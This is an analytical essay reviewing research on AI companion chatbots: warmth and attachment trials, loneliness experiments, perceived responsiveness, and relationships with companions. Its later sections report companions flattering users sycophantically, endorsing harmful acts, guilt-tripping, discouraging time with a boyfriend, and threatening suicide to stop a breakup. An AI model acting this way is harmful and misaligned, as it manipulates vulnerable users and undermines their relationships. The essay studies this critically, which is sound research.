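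The question about future companionship is closer to wanting in the usual sense. People who had used warm chatbots became more inclined to seek AI companionship, and discussing personal topics rather than politics had an even larger effect (+7.5 points). A single session had no clear effect a month later. Repeated contact with a warm chatbot therefore seems to make people want more AI companionship, although the question measured intentions rather than behavior.

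### Moderate warmth had the largest effect

Greater warmth increased attachment only up to a point. Enjoyment, sadness at parting and interest in future companionship all peaked at a steering strength of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may put people off in a similar way.

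They also had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 commercial and open models, released between 2023 and 2025, for how relationship-seeking they were. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment. A company that tuned its model to be as enjoyable as possible would end up near that setting even without aiming for attachment.

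### Saying goodbye

At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. They had reported more sadness at the end of the week's conversations than those who finished immediately (65.6 points compared with 35.9).

This supports the sadness question, because people who said they were sad also acted like it. But the overall difference in goodbyes between warm and cold chatbots was not statistically significant, because goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth but also fairly common with the coldest chatbot. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

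Some of the goodbyes were probably good manners, since people often say "please" and "thank you" to machines. The single-session group helps show how many. Kirk and colleagues describe participants as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. If 44% said goodbye after a month, the odds were 0.79 (0.44 ÷ 0.56), and half of that corresponds to about 28% after one session. Politeness or curiosity could therefore account for well over half of the goodbyes after a month. The rest may not all be an effect of the extra contact, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

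### No benefit to emotional or social health

People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit also faded over the month. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection into one score for emotional health and another for social health. After four weeks, users of warm and cold chatbots differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, and neither difference was statistically significant.

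The trial was large enough to make the result for emotional health fairly precise, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. That would be one point on the 100-point WHO-5 if scores have a standard deviation of 20. Warmth could still have a larger effect over a year, or on people lonelier than average.

Participants who discussed personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations). The personal group was doing about as well as people who had had only one session, and the politics group was doing a little better, so Kirk and colleagues think the personal conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. But that interpretation depends on comparing groups that the researchers had not randomised.

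### Wanting more while liking less

Averages can't show whether enjoyment fell and sadness rose in the same people, so Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in liking and in sadness at parting, then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers call the 23.0% whose wanting rose while their liking fell a dependency profile. They then calculated the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who would have to be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

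number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a warm rather than a cold chatbot, about one more had the profile, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. This would fit with roughly 21% of people having the profile with a cold chatbot and 25% with a warm one. The difference was also one in 23 for discussing personal topics rather than politics. It was one in 11, or about 9.1 percentage points, between people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot and those who discussed politics with a cold one.

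"Harm" is a strong word for this profile, because nobody has shown that people who fit it were worse off. The researchers also classified people only by the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment fell from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 10 to 12 counts the same as someone who came to dread losing a chatbot they no longer liked.

Many people could also have landed in this group by chance. Wanting rose for 68% of participants, and liking fell for 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, we would expect 28% (0.68 × 0.41) to show both. The actual figure was lower, at 23.0%, so wanting and liking tended to move together, as they usually do. We therefore can't use the 23.0% to estimate how many people were becoming dependent.

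The difference between warm and cold chatbots is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. But they used one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase in risk. For warmth alone, the test gave p = 0.025, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 2.5% of the time if warmth had no effect. A two-sided test, which can also detect a decrease, would give about 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance. The combined result is much firmer, with p = 0.002, or about 0.004 if two-sided.

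Even the combined figure of 11 compares two ways of talking to a chatbot, rather than chatbot use with no use, so it doesn't mean that one in 11 companion users becomes dependent. The participants were also ordinary adults paid to take part. People who seek out a companion because they are lonely might react more strongly or get more from it.

Another limitation is that the trial, run in spring 2025, used Llama-3.1-70B, which was much smaller than the leading models even then. Current companions can hold far better conversations, so people might take longer to tire of them. That would reduce the gap between wanting and liking, but it could also make the companions harder to give up.

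### How this compares with long human relationships

Excitement also fades between people. Couples who have been together for ten years are usually less thrilled by each other than they were in the first month, but most would be more upset to part. Since most good marriages follow this pattern, falling excitement and growing attachment are not by themselves a sign of unhealthy dependence.

Kirk and colleagues argue that as a healthy human relationship matures, excitement gives way to a deeper attachment that brings benefits. In their trial, by contrast, participants felt less understood and less connected over time, even as they became sadder about parting. They cite only one study for the human side of this comparison, and it was about marriage and happiness.

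The comparison is also rather unfair because four weeks of short, paid conversations are not much like a marriage. Participants felt less understood over time with both warm and cold chatbots, so the trial's design, including its set topics and repeated questions, may explain part of the decline. A fairer test would have pairs of strangers talk for ten minutes every weekday for a month and answer the same questions. If they came to feel better understood, we could be more confident that chatbots lack something that people provide.

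### What teenagers describe

The trial measured sadness and intentions, but not whether anyone tried to cut down and failed. The best evidence on that so far comes from users' own accounts. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts, apparently by teenagers, about AI companions.

Some posts describe emotional dependence in the full sense. One user gave up sleep, schoolwork and time with people to chat almost every day. Another kept choosing the chatbot over revision although exams were close. A third had a panic attack when they woke to find the site down, and a fourth kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. One user built a replacement for the platform rather than wait for it to come back.

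A researcher who looked only at grades could miss a user's dependence. One teenager did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, and was still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher talked.

There are also signs of the caregiving that De Freitas describes. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot was not real. This is a problem for the idea that companies can prevent dependence by reminding users that they are talking to a machine.

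Other accounts are much more positive. One teenager practised romantic conversations with an AI and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt, as we would expect if the chatbot was serving as a secure base. Another relied on an app to manage their mental health until the platform restricted access for minors.

These posts can't show how common any of this is. The researchers searched for words related to attachment, distress and overuse, so troubled users were far more likely to appear. They also used an AI model to guess which posts came from teenagers, and they paraphrased the posts to protect the writers' privacy. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

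The accounts suggest better questions than how sad someone would be to lose their companion. Namvarpour and colleagues describe an approach that separates frequent use from problematic use by looking for loss of control, bad consequences and the loss of valued activities. A researcher could ask whether users have tried to cut down, what happened when they did, and what they have given up to keep chatting. A teenager who chats for two hours a night but still sleeps, studies and sees friends may simply like the companion, while one who chats for half as long but can't stop before an exam probably has a problem.

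## Interaction quality: feeling understood and confiding in a chatbot

People who become attached to a companion often say that it listens to them. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that Replika has advertised itself as "here to make you feel HEARD". They found such language in 6.5% of Replika's app store reviews, and in 22% of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness.

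Psychologists have studied the feeling of being heard in human relationships for decades and treat it as a central part of a good relationship. A chatbot offers little except conversation, so AI companions should do better on this measure than on almost any other.

### How confiding brings people closer

In 1988 the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed that closeness grows through a repeated exchange, now known as the interpersonal process model of intimacy. Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998) set out its steps in *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process*:

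1. One person reveals something personal, such as a fact, a thought or a feeling.
2. The listener responds, perhaps with sympathy or by revealing something in return.
3. The speaker interprets this response, and may conclude that the listener understands, accepts and cares about them.
4. If so, the speaker feels closer to the listener.

Over many conversations, the speaker forms a general view of how close the relationship is. Reis and Shaver thought the third step, the speaker's impression of the reply, mattered most. Psychologists call this impression perceived responsiveness. If a friend's thoughtful reply comes across as a lecture, the speaker feels no closer. Because the model depends on the speaker's impression, an exchange with a chatbot can in principle go through all four steps even if the chatbot understands nothing.

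Laurenceau and colleagues tested the model by having students fill in a short form after every social interaction of ten minutes or more. In the larger of their two studies, 89 students rated 3,955 one-to-one interactions over two weeks. Students felt closer when they had disclosed more themselves (a standardised coefficient of 0.22), when the other person had disclosed more (0.32), and when they felt understood, accepted and cared for (0.36). Disclosing feelings, such as how painful a breakup was, was associated with closeness (0.37), but disclosing facts, such as how many partners one has had, was not (−0.01).

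The students gave all the ratings themselves right after each conversation, so a pleasant chat could have raised every score. Still, the results fit the model fairly well and suggest that a listener's own disclosures do more than make the speaker feel understood.

### Measuring perceived responsiveness

The shortest common measure has three questions about how much a partner really cares about you, understands the way you feel about things, and appreciates you. Stanton, Selcuk and colleagues (2019) used it in *Perceived Partner Responsiveness, Daily Negative Affect Reactivity, and All-Cause Mortality*. The Perceived Partner Responsiveness Scale is longer, with 12 statements. *Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults* gives "My partner truly listens to me" and "My partner responds to my needs in a timely way" as examples.

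A chatbot that answers within seconds at 3 a.m. would be hard to outscore on the second of these. All 12 statements are also positive, so a user who is simply fond of a companion can agree with every one. The scale doesn't measure what the partner did as a result of understanding the user.

### What it predicts between people

Perceived responsiveness in a marriage is associated with several good outcomes years later. Selcuk, Gunaydin and colleagues (2016) followed more than 2,000 married Americans in *Does Partner Responsiveness Predict Hedonic and Eudaimonic Well-being?* People with more responsive partners gained more over ten years in eudaimonic wellbeing, the sense that one's life has meaning and one is fulfilling one's potential. Urganci (2021) studied 2,856 adults in *Perceived Partner Responsiveness and Depression* and found that higher responsiveness predicted fewer later symptoms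 of depression, even after accounting for earlier symptoms. *Perceived Partner Responsiveness Predicts Diurnal Cortisol Profiles 10 Years Later* links responsiveness to a healthier daily pattern of the stress hormone cortisol.

The link with survival is weaker. Stanton and colleagues followed 1,208 adults for 20 years, during which 100 died. They found no direct link between a partner's responsiveness and death, but they did find an indirect one. People whose partners became more responsive over the first decade were less upset by everyday stress, and people who were less upset by stress were less likely to die in the second decade. The estimate for this indirect link was small (−0.04), and its margin of error almost included zero.

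These four findings all come from one long-running American survey of midlife and rely on the same few questions, so they are not fully independent. They also concern spouses, who do many things for each other besides talking.

### Experiments with warm and cold chatbots

*Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026), published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships, tested whether the same process works with a machine. In the first experiment, 163 people in Italy chatted with a chatbot for eight minutes about anything they liked. The researchers either instructed the chatbot to be warm and empathetic, instructed it to be factual and unemotional, or left it on its default setting.

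People who used a warm chatbot felt closer to it and found it more empathetic and human-like than people who used a default or deliberately unemotional one. They also reported a greater sense of belonging, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*. The default and unemotional chatbots had similar results.

The second experiment, with 158 people, also varied the topic. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones adapted from the "Fast Friends" exercise, which psychologists use to make strangers feel close. The chatbot's tone again affected closeness more than the topic did. Personal questions helped only indirectly. People who were asked them revealed more, those who revealed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

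This is the sequence Reis and Shaver described. The researchers randomly assigned the tone and the questions, so these very probably caused the differences. The later links in the sequence are less certain, because participants rated the chatbot's responsiveness and their closeness to it after the same chat, and either could have caused the other. Most participants were also young adults who had only one conversation, so the experiments show how closeness starts but not whether it lasts.

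It may also matter whether people know they are talking to a machine. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. People's feelings depended on how supportive the partner was, not on whether they thought it was human. However, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners in emotional conversations only when it was labelled as human. Perhaps people care more about who is listening when the subject is painful than when they are sharing good news. Companion users nearly always know they are talking to a chatbot, so results from people who believed they were talking to a human will tend to overstate how well chatbots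 do.

### How much a conversation relieves loneliness

De Freitas and colleagues measured how such conversations affect loneliness. In one experiment, they assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot built on GPT-3, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. They told another group that the chatbot was a person, and analysed only the 37% of that group who believed it. Participants rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 just before and after the 15 minutes.

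| 15 minutes with | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| A chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about a quarter of a standard deviation. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as on par with talking to a person, but the groups were too small to establish that. Going by their test results, the true difference between the chatbot and the human could be six or seven points in either direction, as large as the benefit itself. The 3.7-point gap between the chatbot and YouTube could also be due to chance. The human partner was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a friend.

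In a longer experiment, the relief faded quickly. Participants spent 15 minutes a day talking to a GPT-4 chatbot that remembered them, while a control group only reported how lonely they were. The experiment lasted seven days, and 314 chatbot users and 362 people in the control group completed it. Chatbot users' loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each conversation.

There is no sign that the benefit built up from day to day. If it had, chatbot users' loneliness before each conversation should have fallen faster than the control group's loneliness. The researchers' model implies that it fell by about 1.35 points a day, compared with 1.42 in the control group. Both groups may have improved because a daily check-in felt supportive, as the researchers suggest. In a 2026 review of the work, De Freitas calls the relief acute rather than durable.

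### Why feeling heard matters

To find out what made the difference, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4: the caring companion, a general assistant told to be formal and unemotional, or a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. Participants then rated how much they felt heard from 0 to 100, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes".

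| Chatbot | Feeling heard | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 70.6 | −8.7 |
| General assistant | 24.9 | −2.1 |
| Limited assistant | 11.5 | +0.5 (not significant) |

The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the general assistant did, and the researchers estimate that feeling heard accounted for 6.1 of those points. As in the Italian experiments, that estimate assumes that feeling heard reduced loneliness rather than the reverse. A person whose mood has improved may also judge the chatbot more favorably in retrospect.

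*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version of the research published in the Journal of Consumer Research, reports that neither distraction nor putting one's thoughts into words explains the whole reduction in loneliness. Getting a caring reply also seems to help.

The companion scored 46 points higher than the assistant on feeling heard, even though both ran on the same model and differed mainly in their instructions. A few paragraphs of instructions from a developer can therefore change this score much more than they change loneliness.

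### Intimacy compared with human partners

People in long-running relationships with chatbots also report a lot of intimacy, though a little less than people with human partners. Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026) surveyed 150 American adults for *The Imitation of Intimacy*. Fifty had a relationship with a chatbot, 50 had a long-distance partner and 50 had a partner they saw in person. On a seven-point scale based on Reis and Shaver's model, average intimacy was 5.70 with chatbots, 6.16 with long-distance partners and 6.18 with partners seen in person.

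The researchers report that chatbot relationships were about as satisfying as human ones, but their analysis held intimacy, age and loneliness constant. It therefore compares chatbot users with people who feel equally intimate with a human partner, although chatbot users felt less intimate on average, by about half a standard deviation. Intimacy strongly predicted satisfaction (β = 0.56), so we would expect chatbot users to be about 0.3 standard deviations less satisfied overall (0.56 × 0.5).

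The sample also has problems. Everyone had to confirm that their relationship was intimate before taking part, which excluded people who had tried a companion and felt nothing. The researchers say they recruited people whose relationships had lasted between seven months and a year and a half, yet the average length was nearly two years in both human groups. The chatbot users were 39 on average, compared with 32 for people with a partner nearby. With 50 people in each group, the study is a useful first comparison, but it doesn't establish what is normal for either kind of relationship.

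The participants' written responses are perhaps more telling. People in all three groups used similar words to say they felt understood. But 27 of the 50 chatbot users wanted the relationship to become physical in some way, for instance by giving the chatbot a robot body. They got a lot from the conversations but still felt that something was missing.

### Why do people who confide more feel worse?

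In experiments, confiding in a warm chatbot makes people feel closer to it, and caring conversations make them less lonely. But among Character.AI users who mainly wanted companionship, those more willing to confide had lower wellbeing.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments compare people before and after a conversation, while the survey compares different people. Suppose Hanna's wellbeing is 40 out of 100, and confiding in a chatbot raises it to 46 for the evening. Tom's wellbeing is 70, and he has nothing to confide. A survey of people like them would link confiding to lower wellbeing, even though every conversation helps Hanna.

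Distress probably explains much of the survey result. It would also explain why the link appeared only among people who came for companionship, since people who use a chatbot for entertainment may have happier things to tell it. But if distress explained all of it, making people talk about personal matters shouldn't harm them. Kirk and colleagues' trial, which randomly assigned topics, gives a slight hint that it might, but the difference was tiny and may reflect a missed benefit rather than harm.

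The Reddit study in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* compared changes in people's posts, so stable differences between people can't explain why companion users came to write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. These users may already have been getting worse for other reasons when they started using the companion. Or they may have learned to put feelings into words with a chatbot, and so written about loneliness more openly without being lonelier. They also expressed more emotion in general, which fits the second explanation.

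### A listener with nothing to confide

Confiding in a chatbot may also work less well because the chatbot has no life of its own to talk about. In Laurenceau and colleagues' diary study, the other person's disclosures were linked to closeness even after accounting for how understood the student felt. A friend who hears about a divorce and responds by describing her own takes a risk too. A chatbot can produce a similar story, but it has never been divorced and risks nothing by telling it.

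This may be why chatbot users in the Michigan survey reported less intimacy, since the scale measures disclosure by both partners. It also fits Kleinert and colleagues' finding that the AI lost its advantage when people knew it was an AI. It might also help explain why participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood over the weeks.

But a listener who reveals nothing real would make confiding less rewarding but not harmful. Many people benefit from telling their troubles to a therapist who reveals little about their own life. So this explanation accounts for weaker closeness better than for low wellbeing among the people who confide most.

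### Closeness that leads nowhere else

Confiding in a person can also bring benefits beyond the conversation. A classmate who hears that someone is homesick might save them a seat the next day or invite them to a party. A chatbot can suggest going to the party, but it can't introduce them to anyone there.

In Li's (2025) study, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a short journal entry each day. Li used principles from relationship science to design Sam to give consistent support. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Those students' loneliness fell by about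 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Students felt less negative immediately after texting Sam, much like those who texted a person, but this did not lead to a wider sense of belonging, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. De Freitas and colleagues found much the same pattern in a week-long experiment.

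De Freitas suggests that a human peer may have helped by offering a connection to a wider social network. He also points out that the students paired with a person had briefly met that person face to face, and that the chatbot, Sam, may not have remembered earlier conversations. Either difference could account for some of the gap. A fairer trial would give the chatbot a memory, keep the human pairs from meeting face to face, and count how many new people each student got to know.

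A lack of wider ties is a better explanation for why the relief doesn't last than for why people who confide more are worse off. Confiding in a chatbot would probably lower someone's wellbeing only if it replaced confiding in people, and there is still little evidence that it does. The most plausible explanation for now is that unhappy people confide in chatbots more, and that doing so comforts them without changing much of what made them unhappy.

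### What a high score is evidence of

If a user says that a companion understands and cares about them, a researcher can reasonably conclude that the user feels close to it and finds the conversations comforting. The user will also probably want to come back. For someone who is alone and upset at midnight, an hour of relief is a benefit even if it doesn't last until morning.

The same answer is more informative between spouses, because it partly reflects practical help outside the conversation. This may be one reason responsiveness predicts wellbeing ten years later. A chatbot's understanding and help end with the conversation, unless the user acts on what it said. A chatbot could also score highly by agreeing with everything the user says, including a bad plan.

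Researchers collect nearly all ratings of feeling heard in the minutes after a chat, when the effect is strongest. They could make the measure more useful by asking again the following afternoon, and by also asking whether the user has told anyone else about the problem. A user might feel completely understood after telling a chatbot about her debts on Monday, but still have the debts on Friday and have told nobody who could help her with them.

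## Reciprocity and power: a partner that asks for little and belongs to a company

People who confide in a friend usually have to listen in return, and the friend will eventually need a favour. An AI companion needs nothing from its user, which is part of the appeal. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, found that users of both liked the chatbots' constant availability and "inexhaustible tolerance".

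The company that runs the companion does need something, usually money or attention. It also controls what the companion says and whether it exists. Relationship researchers have written a lot about partners who never ask for anything and about partners with too much power, and a companion user can have both at once.

### How close a relationship with a chatbot can be

Smith and colleagues checked chatbots against each part of the standard definition of a close relationship.

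| Feature | What chatbots can do | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Strong influence | Change some users' moods and habits | The user changes little except the chatbot's replies |
| Frequent contact | Talk many times a day; 19 Replika users in one survey averaged two to three hours daily | Longer or more complex conversations may cost money |
| Diverse activities | Discuss almost anything, from science to sex | Cannot share meals, chores or parenting |
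| Long duration | Keep talking for months or years | Remember earlier conversations poorly |

The last limitation no longer applies to many products. Smith and colleagues expected memory to improve quickly, and users interviewed in 2026 describe companions that bring up small details from days or weeks before. Frequent contact is partly a business target. Microsoft judges XiaoIce by how many turns each conversation lasts, and the average rose from five in the first version to 23 in the sixth.

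The biggest remaining difference is that influence runs mostly one way. A chatbot also doesn't choose its user. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, people talked for 20 minutes to a Replika chatbot, a person online or a person face to face. Conversations with the chatbot were the most positive, but people liked the human partners more and found them more responsive. Smith and colleagues suggest that people value approval more when it comes from someone who could have withheld it. The experiment predates today's language models, so Replika's clumsiness at the time might also explain the result.

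### What people gain and lose by giving things up

Smith and colleagues mainly object that chatbots make only superficial requests. A companion might ask how someone's day went, but users never have to turn down a job in another city or spend Christmas with in-laws for its sake. They therefore miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner, making sacrifices for them and supporting them. People who support others tend to live longer, though healthier people may also be more able to help.

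The evidence on sacrifice is more mixed than this argument suggests. Smith and colleagues cite *When Giving Feels Good* (Kogan and colleagues, 2010), a two-week diary study of 69 couples. People felt happier while making a sacrifice, and more satisfied with the relationship that day, mainly if they were strongly motivated to meet their partner's needs.

Sacrifice can also do harm. Impett, Gable and Peplau (2005), in *Giving Up and Giving In*, asked people in dating relationships why they had made each day's sacrifices. People felt better on days when they gave something up to make their partner happy, but they felt worse and reported more conflict on days when they did it to avoid an argument or a partner's disappointment. Relationships were also less likely to last when people often sacrificed for such reasons. At the extreme, someone who can't afford to leave a violent partner may sacrifice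 a great deal and gain nothing.

Similarly, couples who fight less are generally happier, but some fights are useful. In *When "Negative" Behaviors Are Positive*, McNulty and Russell (2010) followed newlyweds and found that blaming a partner and making demands predicted falling satisfaction when the couple's problems were minor. When the problems were severe, the same behaviour predicted steadier satisfaction, apparently because it helped the problems improve.

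Whether a user loses anything by having an undemanding companion depends on what the companion replaces. A woman with two children and an elderly father will still have plenty of chances to make sacrifices, even if her chatbot needs nothing. Someone who spent their last relationship giving in to avoid rows might benefit from a rest. The argument for harm applies best to a person who has few other close relationships and could have formed one that required something of them.

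### When the chatbot always takes the user's side

A partner with no interests of its own also has little reason to disagree. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is in 11 language models and how it affects people in a dispute.

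On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time. The models did so about 87% of the time, assuming that the reported "48% higher" means percentage points, as it seems to. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had said yes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

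Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments in which people received a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people would think them in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat. The table shows the difference that an endorsing reply made, on seven-point scales.

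| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. Agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

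A friendly tone made no clear difference to these judgments, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI. What the chatbot endorses seems to matter more, so making companions sound colder or reminding users that they are talking to a machine would probably not help much.

The results don't show how much agreement changes people's minds compared with saying nothing, because there was no neutral reply. Some of the difference could come from disapproval making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured people's intentions after one conversation, and they used general-purpose chatbots that companies have since replaced.

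Still, long-term companion users describe the same thing. One young woman said that when she complained about her boyfriend, her AI companion would tell her she was right and he was wrong. It felt good, so she turned to the companion more often. If the companion sides with her every time the couple argue, the boyfriend may get fewer apologies than he deserves, and she may never connect that with the chatbot.

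Companies have little reason to fix the problem on their own. Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. Anat Perry, a social psychologist who was not involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that such comments make people feel good. Agreeable replies would therefore raise scores on a satisfaction survey, even though they made people less willing to apologise.

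### Do companions erode social skills?

Critics worry that people who get used to an always agreeable partner will become worse at dealing with other people. Smith and colleagues suggest that users may come to find it harder to negotiate with real people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) adds that many companions allow insults and let users rewind conversations that went badly. A user could practise being rude for months without anyone leaving in response.

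Defenders reply that companions give nervous people somewhere to practise. In the 20-minute experiment, people who talked to the chatbot worried less about the impression they were making than people who talked to a human. Smith and colleagues quote a user who said they had "blossomed" after meeting their Replika and now did things they once avoided. Users have also described using a companion to explore a sexual identity they did not feel ready to discuss with anyone they knew.

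Both sides could be right about different skills. A shy man can use a chatbot to rehearse asking someone out, and may find the words easier when he does it. He can't learn much from it about being turned down, or about noticing that the other person is bored. Nor can he practise making up after a real quarrel if his companion forgives him at once. How much the rehearsal helps may therefore depend on whether he soon uses what he practised with a person.

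Another defence is that comfort is worth having even if the user learns nothing from it. An elderly man who rarely leaves his home may care more about having someone to talk to than about improving his negotiating skills. Smith and colleagues accept that a companion could be a promising alternative to isolation for people like him.

Nobody has yet shown that using a companion makes social skills decay, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Cheng and colleagues' experiments come closest, but their participants presumably still knew how to apologise and had only become less inclined to. To test for a loss of skill, researchers could have people settle a disagreement with a stranger before and after several months of companion use. Observers who don't know which group each person is in could then rate how well that person listens and compromises.

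### Warning signs from controlling relationships

Many AI companions say they need a great deal, although they need nothing. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. They came from seven countries and used products including Replika, Character.AI, ChatGPT and Claude. Ten relationships were continuing and six had ended. Thirteen participants also shared parts of their chat histories.

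Several of the messages would be warning signs if they came from a human partner.

| Warning sign | What a participant described |
|---|---|
| Professed need | The companion asked over and over whether she really loved it, and her answers never settled the matter |
| Guilt | When he said he was tired of studying, the companion wondered if he would stop talking to it once his life improved |
| Isolation from others | The companion objected to her boyfriend and sent her messages while she was visiting him, claiming that it "could be better" |
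| Obstacles to leaving | When she tried to break up, the companion threatened to kill itself |

The participant who received the suicide threat knew that the companion was not a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to deter her from trying another. Another participant's companion "blocked" her when they argued, and she had to win it back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay for more.

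Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. Their evidence shows what companions wrote, but not always why. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a novel who had a mental illness, so the model may have been playing the part. The company could still have prevented the message. The link between arguments and payment looks more like a business decision. Chen and Hiniker report that more than one participant described it, but give details of only one case.

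The study is also small, and some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships. Participants chose which chats to share. Not every message pushed users away from other people. One companion encouraged its user to go out and meet people, but added that she would always have it in the meantime.

Pressure to stay affects more than a few users. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps, chatbots used at least one manipulative tactic in over 37% of conversations in which users said they were leaving, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

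Messages in which a chatbot professes need may still burden its user, even though its threats lack the force of a violent partner's and she can delete it. An insecure husband may feel better when his wife reassures him, and he may do the same for her next month. Reassuring a chatbot takes effort but benefits nobody, except perhaps the company. If the user does it to avoid feeling guilty, it resembles the kind of sacrifice that leaves people feeling worse.

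Researchers could look for this by asking what users have done to avoid upsetting a companion. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" when she talked to her AI because that got a better reaction. That did little damage by itself, but it would be more worrying if she had cancelled a visit to him, or stayed up late because the companion seemed hurt when she said goodnight.

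### A map of possible causes

Knox and colleagues try to explain such behaviour. They describe 18 potentially harmful traits of companions, four of them in detail, and link each trait to possible causes and harms. They acknowledge that these links are partly speculative. They drew on real incidents and expert discussion, but also on science fiction, and did not test the links.

One path on the map starts with a company that trains its chatbot to keep people talking. This training could lead the chatbot to send clingy or jealous messages, a pattern labeled "high attachment anxiety" on the map. The user might then see friends less often to avoid those messages, and end up with weaker friendships and less control over their life.

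The evidence is weaker for the later steps of this path. Jealous and guilt-inducing messages clearly exist, and in an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, emotional pressure at parting kept people chatting longer. We don't yet know whether the messages make users lose friends. The company's training is also not always the cause of the messages. Language models learn from fiction full of jealous lovers, and some users seek out jealous characters. Character.AI has hosted one called "possessive boyfriend".

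Knox and colleagues also point out that relationships with companions have no natural end. People drift apart or move away, but a companion is always there, and leaving it can feel like abandonment. They quote a Replika user who stopped talking to his companion for a day because he worried about what would happen to her when he was no longer around. One possible remedy comes from the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s. Some Tamagotchis died if their owners neglected them, which upset children, but others grew up, found a partner and moved out. A companion could also become more independent over time, so that the user needn't feel guilty about leaving.

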